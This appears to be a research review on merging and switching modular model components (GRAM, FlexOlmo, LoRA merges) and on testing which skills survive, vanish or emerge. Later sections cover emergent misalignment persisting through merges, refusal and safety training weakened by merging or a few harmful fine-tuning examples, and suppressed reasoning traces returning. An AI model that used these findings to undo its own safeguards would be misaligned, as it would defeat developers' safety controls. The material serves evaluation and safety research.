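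The inference is weaker for removed skills, which matter more for access control. Virology is off in eight of the sixteen configurations. Roland and colleagues measured four of those, with either no module on or one of the other three. They did not report how well the model predicts virology text when two or three of the other modules are on, and the test with all four doesn't help because it includes the virology module. A customer with access to cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, but not virology, would be using an untested configuration. Lisp code probably doesn't help a model predict virology papers, but a developer with separate modules for virology, immunology and genetics would have more reason to worry.

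The tests also limit the conclusion, because they measured only prediction loss and each text came from a single domain. The comparison shows high retention and something close to weight disentanglement, since the other three modules barely disturbed the model on virology text. But no task required two modules at once, so the results don't show whether skills from two modules can combine into a new one. The researchers also didn't turn any of these models into a chat assistant, so they don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

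### Why GRAM might combine better than LoRA

Roland and colleagues write that they have no clear explanation for why GRAM's modules combine more reliably. The shape of the modules is probably not the main reason. In models with 100 million parameters, the team also trained GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules, and trained small blocks like GRAM's on top of a frozen model. Performance depended much more on the training method than on the kind of module. However, they don't mention running several modules together in this comparison, so it doesn't settle whether shape matters when modules are combined.

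The LoRA adapters also trained on some general text, one adapter at a time, so exposure to general text doesn't distinguish the two methods either. One remaining difference is that GRAM's core block keeps learning while modules switch on and off, whereas the LoRA adapters train on a frozen base. The core block might learn to produce activations that an extra module's output disturbs less. Training GRAM as usual but freezing the core block halfway through could test this.

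The difference between GRAM and LoRA might also be smaller if the LoRA adapters' mixing weights were tuned. Roland and colleagues describe summing the adapters but don't mention tuning these weights. In the merges of public adapters that Aharon and colleagues tested, halving the weights removed nearly all of the loss on school maths problems, although lower weights would also weaken each adapter's own skill. GRAM needed no such tuning with four modules, which is a practical advantage whatever causes the difference.

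### Millions of switchable parts

Around the same time, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to individual documents. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 switchable ones, and each article had its own random set of 100 from the pool. Facts that appear in many articles tend to settle in the shared neurons, while a fact from a single article settles in that article's set. When the target article's set was replaced with that of the most similar other article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the target article but kept facts that several articles share.

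Ghosal and colleagues tested one article's set of neurons at a time, so their results don't show what several sets do together. Permanently zeroing one article's neurons barely affects any other article, because two articles' sets share only 1.25 neurons on average. But the overlaps add up, and zeroing the sets of 80 random articles would remove about 63% of the pool (1 − 0.9875⁸⁰). Every remaining article would lose a similar share of its own neurons. Never turning on an unwanted set avoids this problem but leaves its weights in the model.

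### FlexOlmo's separately trained experts

GRAM needs all its data in one training run, whereas FlexOlmo's data owners train their experts separately. In Shi and colleagues' method, each owner trains an expert next to a frozen copy of the public model's block, with the attention layers also frozen. The experts therefore all learn to work with the same fixed block, although they are never trained together before the developer assembles the model. Each owner also trains the router row that scores its own expert, and the developer stacks these rows to form the full router.

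This preparation raised average performance over 24 tasks from 38.8 to 46.7 in a version with a public expert and three others, for maths, code and educational text. The maths score rose from 19.3 to 51.5. Averaging the weights of ordinary fine-tuned models scored 39.6 across the tasks. A further round of router training on public text raised FlexOlmo's average to 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

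The full version has the public expert and seven others, four of which are active for any token. Here are its scores next to those of specialists, which are copies of the public model that Shi and colleagues trained further on one dataset:

| Test | Public model | Specialist | FlexOlmo | Share of the specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 90% |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 | 81% |
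| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 73% |
| Questions on scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 | 159% |

The last column is close to retention as defined for merges, except that the specialists are whole models, not the experts inside FlexOlmo. The combination kept most of each specialist's gain, though the share varied between skills. Its scientific-paper score exceeds the specialist's partly because other data also helps. For instance, the maths specialist scored 50.7 on the scientific-paper questions.

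FlexOlmo offers a firmer guarantee of removal than GRAM. In FlexOlmo, only an owner's own expert and router row learn from that owner's data, so deleting them removes everything the model learned from it. GRAM lets dual-use text update the shared weights in up to half of its batches. But FlexOlmo's guarantee doesn't make it predictable how the remaining modules behave together. Shi and colleagues report removing only one expert, the one for news, which made the model worse at writing news articles and changed little on other tasks.

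### What happens to the remaining experts

Switching off a module in GRAM removes one term from a sum. In a model with a router, the developer must also decide what happens to tokens that would have used the missing expert. The router can pick a replacement or use one fewer expert, and the remaining experts can keep their weights or have them increased to compensate.

Whether the remaining experts' weights are rescaled can matter more than which experts are missing. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) switched off half the experts in several public models and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better). The intact DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a perplexity of 9. With the same half of its experts off, perplexity rose to 17 when the remaining weights were left unchanged and to 258,622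 when they were scaled to sum to 1.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite trains with expert weights that sum to less than 1. If the remaining weights for some token sum to 0.2, scaling them to 1 makes the experts' combined output five times larger, in layer after layer. Qwen3-30B scales its weights to sum to 1 during training. With half its experts off, keeping that rule gave a perplexity of about 11, while using unscaled weights gave 112. The intact model's perplexity was 8. Cheng and colleagues correctly predicted the worst method for all five models from the rule each model had used in training. A list of active experts therefore does not fully specify a routed model's configuration. An evaluator also needs to know how the software reweights those experts, and test results under one rule may not apply under another.

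### Training on subsets of every size

Removing experts usually harms a routed model because the experts often specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation rather than subjects, so every subject needs nearly all of them. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains groups of experts to specialise by subject without using subject labels. Its model has 128 experts in each layer, and eight of them process each token. In training, the router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, based on its average scores across the tokens. It then chooses each token's experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that are used together come to specialise in the same subjects, such as health or politics.

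To make a smaller model for one subject, the developer runs a few example questions through the router and keeps the experts with the highest average scores. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. A standard model with the same design lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. With all experts on, the two models performed about equally well.

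Wang and colleagues chose each subset of experts to suit the subject they then tested. Randomly chosen subsets quickly fell to the level of guessing, so EMO supports only some combinations of experts. The researchers did not check whether a subset had lost the subjects it was meant to exclude. They suggest withholding experts on dangerous biology from some users, but they would need a test like GRAM's removed-domain measurements to show that this works. In a preliminary test of recombination, they fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the fine-tuned subset alone.

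EMO also provides direct evidence on whether a model has to practise a configuration in training. Wang and colleagues trained one version with a fixed pool of 32 experts per document and another with a random pool size for each document. They then tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

| Experts kept | Trained with pools of 32 | Trained with pools of random size |
|---|---|---|
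| 8 | 29.6% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 34.4% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 36.6% | 37.0% |
| 64 | 35.6% | 37.7% |
| 128 (all) | 33.6% | 38.1% |

The version trained with pools of 32 did best with 32 experts and lost 3 points when all 128 were available, because it had not been trained to choose among so many. Varying the pool size during training removed this loss and improved accuracy at every size tested. GRAM maintained its virology performance in a configuration it had not been trained in, but it has no router for extra modules to disrupt, and its test involved only four modules. A developer who plans to offer pairs and triples of modules could include some of those combinations in training, as EMO does with pool sizes. Roland and colleagues did not try this with labelled data.

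## Whether a combination can do what none of its parts can

Besides losing a skill, a combination could gain an ability or a fault that no test of the separate modules would have shown. Researchers usually call this emergence, but the word covers three different things, and an evaluator would need a different test for each.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The most ordinary case is a compound task in which each module supplies one step. Suppose the base model gets each step of a two-step task right 20% of the time, so it completes the task 4% of the time. Module A raises the success rate on step one to 90%, and module B does the same for step two. With either module alone, the model completes the task 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). With both, it succeeds 81% of the time. The jump is large, but an evaluator who had measured the two steps separately could have predicted it.

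A capability is superadditive when it is stronger in the combination than the modules' separate effects would predict. A simple example is the threshold neuron, which outputs nothing until enough modules are on. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured a superadditive capability in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, where they tested whether a model could name a secret word that another model was hiding. The base model scored 0 and two separately trained adapters each scored at most 9.5%, so their separate effects sum to at most 19%. A single adapter trained on both adapters' data reached 23.7%.

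Pass/fail scoring can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if all ten are right. The base model gets each word right 50% of the time, and each module adds 20 percentage points.

| | Base | A alone | B alone | Both | Prediction from adding the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound task, both steps right | 4% | 18% | 18% | 81% | 32% |
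| Ten-word answer, share of words right | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Ten-word answer, all words right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 35% | 5.6% |

The share of correct words is exactly additive, but the pass/fail score for the same answers is six times its additive prediction. An evaluator can show that this kind of jump comes from pass/fail scoring by grading answers more finely, and can explain an excess on a compound task by testing its steps. A capability is superadditive if neither check accounts for the excess. The secret word meets this standard only when effects are measured in percentage points, because a rule that multiplies the modules' effects gives no prediction when the base score is 0.

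### Maths problems solved with code

The best-known evidence that a merge can gain an ability comes from *LoRA Soups* by Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024). They trained one adapter on maths and another on code, both for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers. In one problem, apple pies are each cut into 425,558 pieces. The model reads eight worked examples and then writes a short Python program, which is run to get the answer, so it has to both work out what to calculate and write code that runs.

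The merge adds the two adapters' weight changes together, scaled by a separate pair of mixing weights for each layer. Only those mixing weights were trained, on a small sample of the original maths and code data that included no examples of the compound task.

| Model | GSM-Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Maths adapter | 14.2% |
| Both, merged | 21.1% |
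| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |

If the adapters' separate gains simply added up, the merge would have solved 16.3% of the problems. It solved 4.8 points more. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the merge solved at least 5% of the problems, or about 63, that neither adapter could. The argument assumes that neither adapter failed on any problem the base model could solve. If so, the two adapters together solved at most 16.3% of the problems, and the merge must have solved the other problems it got right by combining their skills.

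They call this assumption reasonable, but it needs checking because the maths adapter that Aharon and colleagues tested made its base model worse at school maths. Without the assumption, the two adapters could have solved up to 22.2% of the problems between them, more than the merge solved. Comparing the lists of solved problems would show how many new ones the merge solved, but they report only the bound. The true number could also be well above 63, since the two adapters probably solved many of the same problems.

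The result is better explained by a compound task than by a superadditive capability. If each adapter improves a different step of the task, their effects should multiply. The code adapter multiplied the base score by 1.36 and the maths adapter by 2.40, which predicts 19.3% for the pair. The merge scored only 1.8 points higher, well within the margin of error for a test of this size.

More surprisingly, merging beat training on both datasets, partly because the jointly trained adapter sometimes failed to write a program at all, despite the eight examples. The merged models wrote a program more than 99% of the time.

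Another of their tests is closer to what worries evaluators. They trained one adapter on the text of a *Dungeons & Dragons* game manual and another on general instructions, then asked questions about the game without showing the model the manual. The instruction adapter did better than the manual adapter, and the merged adapter did better than either. A module can apparently hold knowledge that hardly shows in a test until it is merged with another module that has learned to answer questions.

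### Questions that both parents got wrong

Ueda, Portet and colleagues merged whole models instead of adapters in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025). They took versions of Llama-3-8B that other groups had trained further on finance, maths or Japanese text. They first merged each version with the base model to restore general skills, then merged the resulting finance and maths models with each other. The models that go into a merge are called its parents here.

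On a benchmark of 18 financial tasks, the base model averaged 24.9, the finance parent 36.5, the maths parent 27.4 and the merge 38.9. Ueda and colleagues describe the merge's gain over the better parent as emergence. But adding both parents' gains to the base score gives about 39, so on average the merge scored roughly what it would have if the gains had simply added up. The comparison is rough because the merge did not add both parents' changes at full strength, and the researchers picked the best of nine mixing weights by benchmark score.

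They also looked for individual questions that only the merge could answer, and describe one in detail. The question gives a table of a company's investment gains and losses and asks for the change between 2017 and 2018 if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The 2017 figure was −$46 million, so the answer is $66 million. The finance parent took the wrong number from the table and answered $5 million. The maths parent wrote about unrelated figures. The merge answered correctly, and the researchers attribute this to a combination of the finance parent's ability to read documents and the maths parent's ability to do arithmetic.

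The merge's own working is inconsistent. It first describes −$46 million as the change between 2016 and 2017, then correctly uses it as the value for 2017. The researchers also give an example where the merge did worse than one of its parents. Asked how much revenue would have grown from $1,114 million if the next year's figure had been $2,000 million, the maths parent correctly answered 79.5%. The merge needlessly rescaled the earlier year's revenue and answered 0.81%.

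Any moderate change to a model might make it solve one question it used to fail and fail one it used to solve. Suppose each parent independently has a 20% chance of solving a certain kind of question, depending on small details such as the wording of the prompt. Both parents will fail 64% of such questions. If an evaluator retests either parent on those failures with slightly different wording, that parent will solve 20% of them without having learned anything. To show a new ability, Ueda and colleagues would need to count the questions that only the merge solves, which their text does not report, and compare that number with a control, such as a merge of two finance models trained with different random seeds.

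In both studies, the gains came from pairs. Adding the Japanese model lowered Ueda and colleagues' financial average from 38.9 to 37.8, or from 38.4 to 31.6 when they used TIES. In Prabhakar and colleagues' only test with three adapters, each trained on a different prompt format, every merge did worse than joint training.

### MERGEvolve and the guessing baseline

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, do report a rate for questions that all the parents failed. They trained ten adapters on different kinds of instruction data for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method, MERGEvolve, works in two stages:

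1. Score the ten adapters on 200 practice questions from the target benchmark, and merge them with mixing weights based on their ranking.
2. Make ten copies of the merged model with small random changes to the weights, score the copies on the practice questions, and move the merged model towards the changes that helped. Do this ten times.

They then took the test questions that all ten adapters had answered wrongly and measured how many the final model got right, which they call the emergent capability rate. Blind guessing is a useful comparison because its chance of being right doesn't depend on which questions the adapters failed.

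| Benchmark | Final model, on questions all ten adapters failed | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science, usually four options) | 13.95% | about 25% |
| MMLU (57 subjects, four options) | 9.46% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 7.81% | 10% or slightly more |
| DROP (short answers about a passage) | 6.32% | near 0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 2.26% | near 0 |

The final model did worse than random guessing on all three multiple-choice tests. It resembles its parents, so it picks their wrong answers more often than a guesser would. The model may still have some new knowledge, but these rates provide no evidence of it.

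Random variation between attempts might explain the DROP and MATH results, although guessing can't. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions includes 200 that no adapter ever solves and 200 that each adapter has a 10% chance of solving. If the adapters' successes are independent, all ten will fail about 70 of the second group (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35), making 270 failures in total. A fresh attempt by any one adapter would solve about 7 of these 270 questions, or 2.6%, which is higher than the final model's rate on MATH.

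The number of questions is also small. The best single adapter solved 14.3% of the 1,000 MATH questions, so there were at most 857 that every adapter failed, and 2.26% of 857 is about 19. For DROP, answer format could also explain the result. The benchmark requires an exact match with the reference answer, and MERGEvolve tuned its model on DROP practice questions, while the ten adapters had no such tuning. Wang and colleagues report neither a guessing baseline nor a rerun. A suitable rerun would add random changes of the same size to a single adapter's model, because repeating a test with identical settings may reproduce the same wrong answers.

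Even a rerun would not isolate the effect of combining modules. The random search in stage 2 adds weight changes that none of the ten adapters contained, and it uses data from the target task to choose them.

### A control with random adapters

A merge can also beat its best part without using any skill from the others. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to use them to improve performance on 62 tasks. For each task, they used 100 labelled examples both to train a new adapter and to tune the mixing weights of 30 public adapters merged with it.

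The new adapters alone averaged 65.7% accuracy, and the merges averaged 67.5%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the 30 public adapters with random numbers of a similar size, accuracy was still 67.2%. They suspect that tuning so many mixing weights keeps the new adapter from fitting its 100 examples too closely, though the standard methods for preventing this didn't match the gain.

Skills did transfer between adapters when the tasks were closely related. Merging a task's adapter with the most helpful ones from the other 61 tasks worked better than merging it with random numbers. The advantage shrank when the researchers left out the most helpful adapters, and it was almost gone once they had excluded the top 20. Studies that report a new ability in a merged model rarely include a control like this, and outscoring both parents isn't enough to show that the merged model has combined their skills.

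### An ability that joint training produced and merging did not

Zhou and Rodolà provide the most direct evidence of a limit. They studied activation oracles, adapters that let a model read another model's activations and answer questions about them. They used three published oracles. One parent was trained to answer classification questions about activations, the other was trained to answer questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, and the joint oracle was trained on both tasks.

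The test used target models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. None of the oracles had trained on this task. To exclude easy cases, Zhou and Rodolà counted only prompts where the base model didn't already reveal the word.

| Oracle (Qwen3-8B) | Secret words found |
|---|---|
| Better of the two parents | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the parents | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Joint oracle | 23.7% |

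The merges included plain addition at various mixing weights and TIES. The best one reached 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words but kept 84% of its advantage on the classification task. It beat both parents by about 3 points but fell far short of joint training.

To explain the gap, they compared the weight changes. The possible weighted sums of two weight changes form a limited set called their span. Suppose a model has three weights, one parent's change is (1, 0, 0), the other's is (0, 1, 0) and the joint change is (3, 1, 4). Any weighted sum of the parents' changes has 0 as its last number. The closest sum to the joint change is (3, 1, 0), which is the projection of the joint change onto the span, and the remainder is (0, 0, 4). The squared length of the joint change is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, and the projection accounts for 10 of that, or 38%.

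For the real oracles, the projection accounted for 37% of the joint change's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on a Gemma model. Choosing separate mixing weights for every matrix raised this only to 40% and 33%. The parents' changes were almost at right angles to each other, so they weren't cancelling out. Mixing them could not reproduce most of the joint oracle's weight change.

Zhou and Rodolà then tested the two pieces separately on Qwen3-8B. The projection alone found 9.7% of the secret words, about as many as an ordinary merge, and the remainder alone found none. As they gradually added the remainder back to the projection, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 23.7%, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. So the remainder was useful only in combination with the projection, and the ability didn't switch on at some threshold.

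Restoring the full remainder had to restore the accuracy, because the projection plus the remainder is by definition the joint oracle. The informative findings are the smooth rise and the remainder's score of 0. The share of squared length outside the span is hard to interpret because most of it may be training noise, as it was in Khan and colleagues' small model. Two joint oracles trained with different random seeds might also lie largely outside each other's span and yet behave alike. Projecting one joint oracle onto another would show how much of the missing 63% is noise.

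The merges' low scores don't depend on this geometry, but they were measured on one ability in one model. The span argument also applies only to weighted sums. Brief training after the merge, as in READ, can move the model outside the span, and a router that runs each adapter on different tokens might too. Zhou and Rodolà tested neither method.

### Broad misalignment in one parent or both

Zhou and Rodolà's two other findings concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions too. It is called "emergent" because nobody trained the model to do this. They used published adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, for two base models. They had another language model grade the answers and calculated the share it judged misaligned.

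First they merged the medical adapter with the financial one. The two were trained to behave differently but have the same broad misalignment. Then they merged a misaligned adapter with a harmless one rescaled to the same size. In the table, the partner's share is its mixing weight, and the misaligned adapter gets the rest. When both adapters are misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of their separate rates.

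| Base model | Partner | Share 0.1 | Share 0.25 | Share 0.4 | Share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Also misaligned | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

When both parent adapters were broadly misaligned, almost all of the misalignment remained after merging. When only one was, mixing them equally removed nearly all of it. Neither case shows a new fault that testing each module alone would miss, because an evaluator who asked each adapter general questions would have found the misalignment before the merge.

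The harmful advice that the adapters were trained to give survived merging better than the broad misalignment did. With a harmless partner at a share of 0.4, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing weights, the harmful advice survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Two other partners, a maths adapter and a retrieval adapter, showed the same pattern on Llama. An evaluator who tests a merge only with general questions may therefore conclude that it is safe when it still gives dangerous medical advice.

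Because these figures depend on a pass/fail score, Zhou and Rodolà checked whether the cut-off had created the pattern. Their judge scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but its alignment score is below 30. They recalculated the results with five other pairs of cut-offs. Between 19 and 22 of the 28 comparisons remained significant, and none reversed. They were responding to a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, which asked whether the sudden abilities reported in larger language models were produced by the choice of score.

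The difference seems to come from how the adapters store the two behaviours. When Zhou and Rodolà deleted random weights from a misaligned adapter without merging it, the trained behaviour survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. They conclude that the trained behaviour has more redundancy. Deleting only the smallest weights did much less damage. Keeping the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's weights preserved 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none.

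The rate of loss also depends on the merging method and the partner. On Qwen, with a harmless partner at a 10% share, plain addition kept 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. A 10% share of the retrieval adapter, merged in without rescaling, was enough to remove both the broad misalignment and the narrow harmful advice.

### Two facts in two adapters

Some questions require joining two facts, which a developer may have put in different modules. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this with two adapters. One learned who is married to whom, and the other learned where each spouse lives. The researchers combined the adapters either by averaging them or by using Arrow, a router that picks adapters for each token by how well the activations match each adapter's main directions. They then asked where a person's spouse lives. They invented all the relationships,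 sometimes between real people and real cities, so the base models couldn't already know the answers.

With just these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10% in six models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

Chen and colleagues explain why with a simplified, one-layer model. Suppose an adapter changes a single fact, and h is the pattern of activations for the prompt that asks about it. The smallest weight change that replaces the old answer with the new one is

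ΔW = (new answer − old answer) hᵀ / (h · h).

On a different prompt with activations g, this adapter pushes the output towards its new answer with strength (h · g)/(h · h), which measures how much the two prompts overlap. For example, one adapter might store that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the other that Frosk lives in London. The question "Where does Zint's spouse live?" partly overlaps with both adapters' prompts. If the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.4, the output moves 0.6 of the way towards "Frosk" and 0.4 of the way towards "London". The layer mixes the two answers and does not use the first to look up the second. The second adapter would push towards "London" about as strongly if the question were about anyone else's spouse.

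A model with many layers could in principle find the spouse in one layer and the city in a later one, so the proof doesn't settle what large models can do. The experiments suggest that large models can join the facts if both adapters have also learned how to join facts. Chen and colleagues added data about fictional people to the adapters' training, then repeated the test on the original facts, which were still split between the two adapters.

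| Extra training data in both adapters | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 1–9% |
| Single facts and two-step questions with the reasoning written out | 94.1% | 74–95% |
| Single facts and two-step questions without the reasoning | 3.9% | 1–12% |
| Two-step questions with the reasoning, but no single facts | 65.7% | 40–87% |
| Single facts and written-out reasoning about partly different relationships | 92.2% | 43–92% |

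Most of the improvement came from the written-out reasoning, which didn't have to involve exactly the same relationships. Both adapters needed this reasoning, and when only one had the full set of extra data, accuracy was between 9% and 35%.

The published version of this work, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (2026), extends the tests to writing code across languages and to questions on history and geography. It again finds that reuse often fails unless the adapters' training data share a template for the solution, such as a pattern of reasoning or reusable code. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that merged adapters rely more on matching familiar patterns than on logic. The models in the second row of the table still combined facts, though no single adapter contained them all.

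These results seem to conflict with the success of LoRA Soups on maths and code. Chen and colleagues point out that GSM-Hard mostly changes the numbers in familiar problems and keeps their form. They trained their own adapters on simpler maths problems and tested them on ones with extra clauses. Averaging the adapters raised a small general model's score from 5% to 10% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score from 68% to 34%. LoRA Soups also gave its models eight examples of how to turn a maths problem into a program, so they didn't have to work out how to join the two skills. In the marriage test, the facts existed only in the adapters, and without the extra data nothing in training showed the models how to connect them.

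### Dual-use tasks that need two modules

None of these experiments used a dangerous task that requires two modules, such as one that needs both virology and cybersecurity. The closest are the compound tasks in maths and code, where the results suggest that a merge can do much better than either adapter if the base model can already connect the steps. In that case, two modules could each stay within a safety limit but exceed it when combined.

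The failures on secret words and two-step facts offer limited reassurance. A developer who trains every module on step-by-step solutions in one style may be supplying the template that let Chen and colleagues' adapters work together. The game-manual test also suggests that a module with dangerous knowledge may score poorly alone because it hasn't learned to answer questions, then do much better when combined with a general instruction module.

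It's also unclear whether results for merged adapters apply to modules built to be switched on and off, such as GRAM's. A harmless experiment could test this with a task that would draw on two of GRAM's four modules, such as writing a Lisp program to simulate how a virus spreads.

An evaluator could run such a task with neither module, with each alone and with both. They could also test each step separately, supplying the correct result of the other step. If the pair's score matches the product of the success rates on the steps, testing the steps would have been enough to predict it. A much higher score would be evidence of a superadditive capability, provided the gain also appears under a finer measure than pass or fail and doesn't appear when random weights replace one of the modules.

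## How refusals and suppressed behaviour change in a merge

Some training teaches a model to stop doing something it can already do, such as answering dangerous questions or writing out its reasoning. If a merge undoes this training, the model does what the developer wanted to prevent, even if no module in the merge contains harmful material. By comparison, a model that loses a coding skill in a merge codes about as badly as its base model.

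### Suppressing a behaviour and adding a skill

Suppose a base model nearly always writes out its reasoning before it answers. One module teaches it to give only the answer. A second module was trained on medical textbooks, which contain no examples of such reasoning, but it makes long explanations a little more likely. In the table, the lead is the logit for starting with reasoning minus the logit for answering directly. The modules' effects on the lead add exactly.

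| Model | Lead | Chance of written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 95% |
| Suppressing module alone | −3 | 5% |
| Medical module alone | 5 | 99% |
| Both, mixing weights 1 | −1 | 27% |
| Both, mixing weights 0.5 | 1 | 73% |

The medical module raises the chance by 4 points alone, which an evaluator could easily overlook, but by 22 points when added to the suppressing module. Halving the mixing weights does more damage, because it weakens the suppression while the base model's tendency stays at full strength. At half weight, the chance would be 50% even if the medical module had no effect on reasoning.

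Where the suppression is stored affects what single-module tests can detect. If the base model is a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, testing each module alone shows whether that module weakens the refusals. If the refusals come from a separate safety module, testing the other modules alone can't show whether the refusals survive the merge.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes experiments that changed how often models refuse by removing or amplifying a few directions in their activations, though this evidence covers only the model families tested. Fine-tuning can easily damage such directions. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to weaken them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama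 model.

### Reasoning traces that came back

*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, from early 2026, describes a merge that seems to have undone suppression by accident. The experiment used Qwen3-14B, a model that normally writes out its reasoning (a reasoning trace) before answering. One adapter was trained on medical text and the other on instructions and answers. The merge was

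W = W₀ + αΔW_medical + (1 − α)ΔW_instruction,

with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. As the medical adapter's share grew, answers began to include signs of reasoning, such as the tag that opens a trace, although the prompt forbade them and the instruction adapter was meant to suppress them. A second pair of adapters gave the same trend.

The paper reports a 3- to 15-fold increase in reasoning traces, but this figure compares the medical adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), so it doesn't measure a mixture. The paper also reports that the pattern holds across eight model families, but its detailed results for those families come from models with no adapters.

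Those results do show that the prompt has a large effect. The unmodified Qwen3-8B showed signs of reasoning in 98–99% of answers to a plain prompt and in 1–2% when the prompt asked it not to show its reasoning. A stricter prompt, which named the forbidden tag, brought the rate back up to 64–72%. Rewording the ban therefore changed the rate more than changing adapters reportedly did under the strict prompt.

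The paper places the conflict in the last 6 to 10 layers. Activations under the plain and strict prompts were nearly identical in early layers and diverged in these final ones, mostly along a single direction. Simple classifiers could also predict from the activations there whether a trace would appear. The paper proposes that the base model's original training creates this direction, the instruction adapter suppresses it, and the medical adapter reactivates it.

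To test this, the experiment removed a similar direction from the logits before the model chose each token:

z′ = z − γ(u · z)u,

where z is the list of logits, u is the direction and γ is the strength of the correction. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers that broke the strict format fell from over 80% to under 35%.

This is good evidence that one direction strongly influences whether a trace appears, but weaker evidence about merging. Layers were compared between two prompts, not between merged and unmerged models, and one would expect a difference in what a model is about to write to appear in the final layers. The correction was tested on a model without merged adapters.

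Dilution could also explain the returning traces, because increasing α weakens the instruction adapter. Running the instruction adapter alone at a weight of 1 − α would show how much the medical adapter contributes. The paper acknowledges that the training data may have contained written-out reasoning, in which case the medical adapter might have learned the behaviour directly.

Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner case of dilution in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*. They fine-tuned reasoning models on answers that contained no reasoning, then averaged each result with the original model. This is equivalent to giving the fine-tuning a mixing weight below 1, with no second module involved. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker model to summarise text, its score rose from 83.8 to 91.6, but it stopped writing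 out its reasoning entirely. The merged model scored 88.2, which is 56% of the gain, and wrote out its reasoning in every answer.

Feng and colleagues chose the mixing weights to bring the reasoning traces back, so their results show that mixing can restore them but not how often this would happen by accident. They also found that the share of answers with reasoning usually drops quickly once the mixing weight passes a threshold, which differs between models. One of their four models, Olmo3, never lost its traces in the main runs. It lost some of them only in a trial with a much higher learning rate, which changed the weights more than ten times as much, and it still wrote out its reasoning about 86% of the time.

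A behaviour can also affect a model's answers without being visible in them. In *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026), a model trained on reasoning traces and merged at a strength of 0.25 showed no explicit reasoning but kept its improved scores. At 0.5, most of its answers included explicit reasoning. Checking only for explicit reasoning at 0.25 would have missed the effect of the training.

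### A refusing model merged with a classifying one

In the reasoning experiments, the suppressed behaviour came back. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, where refusal survived the merge and the other skill disappeared. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm and the other to refuse attacks (prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers). They then merged the two copies at equal weights using four methods.

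| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge, plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge, SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
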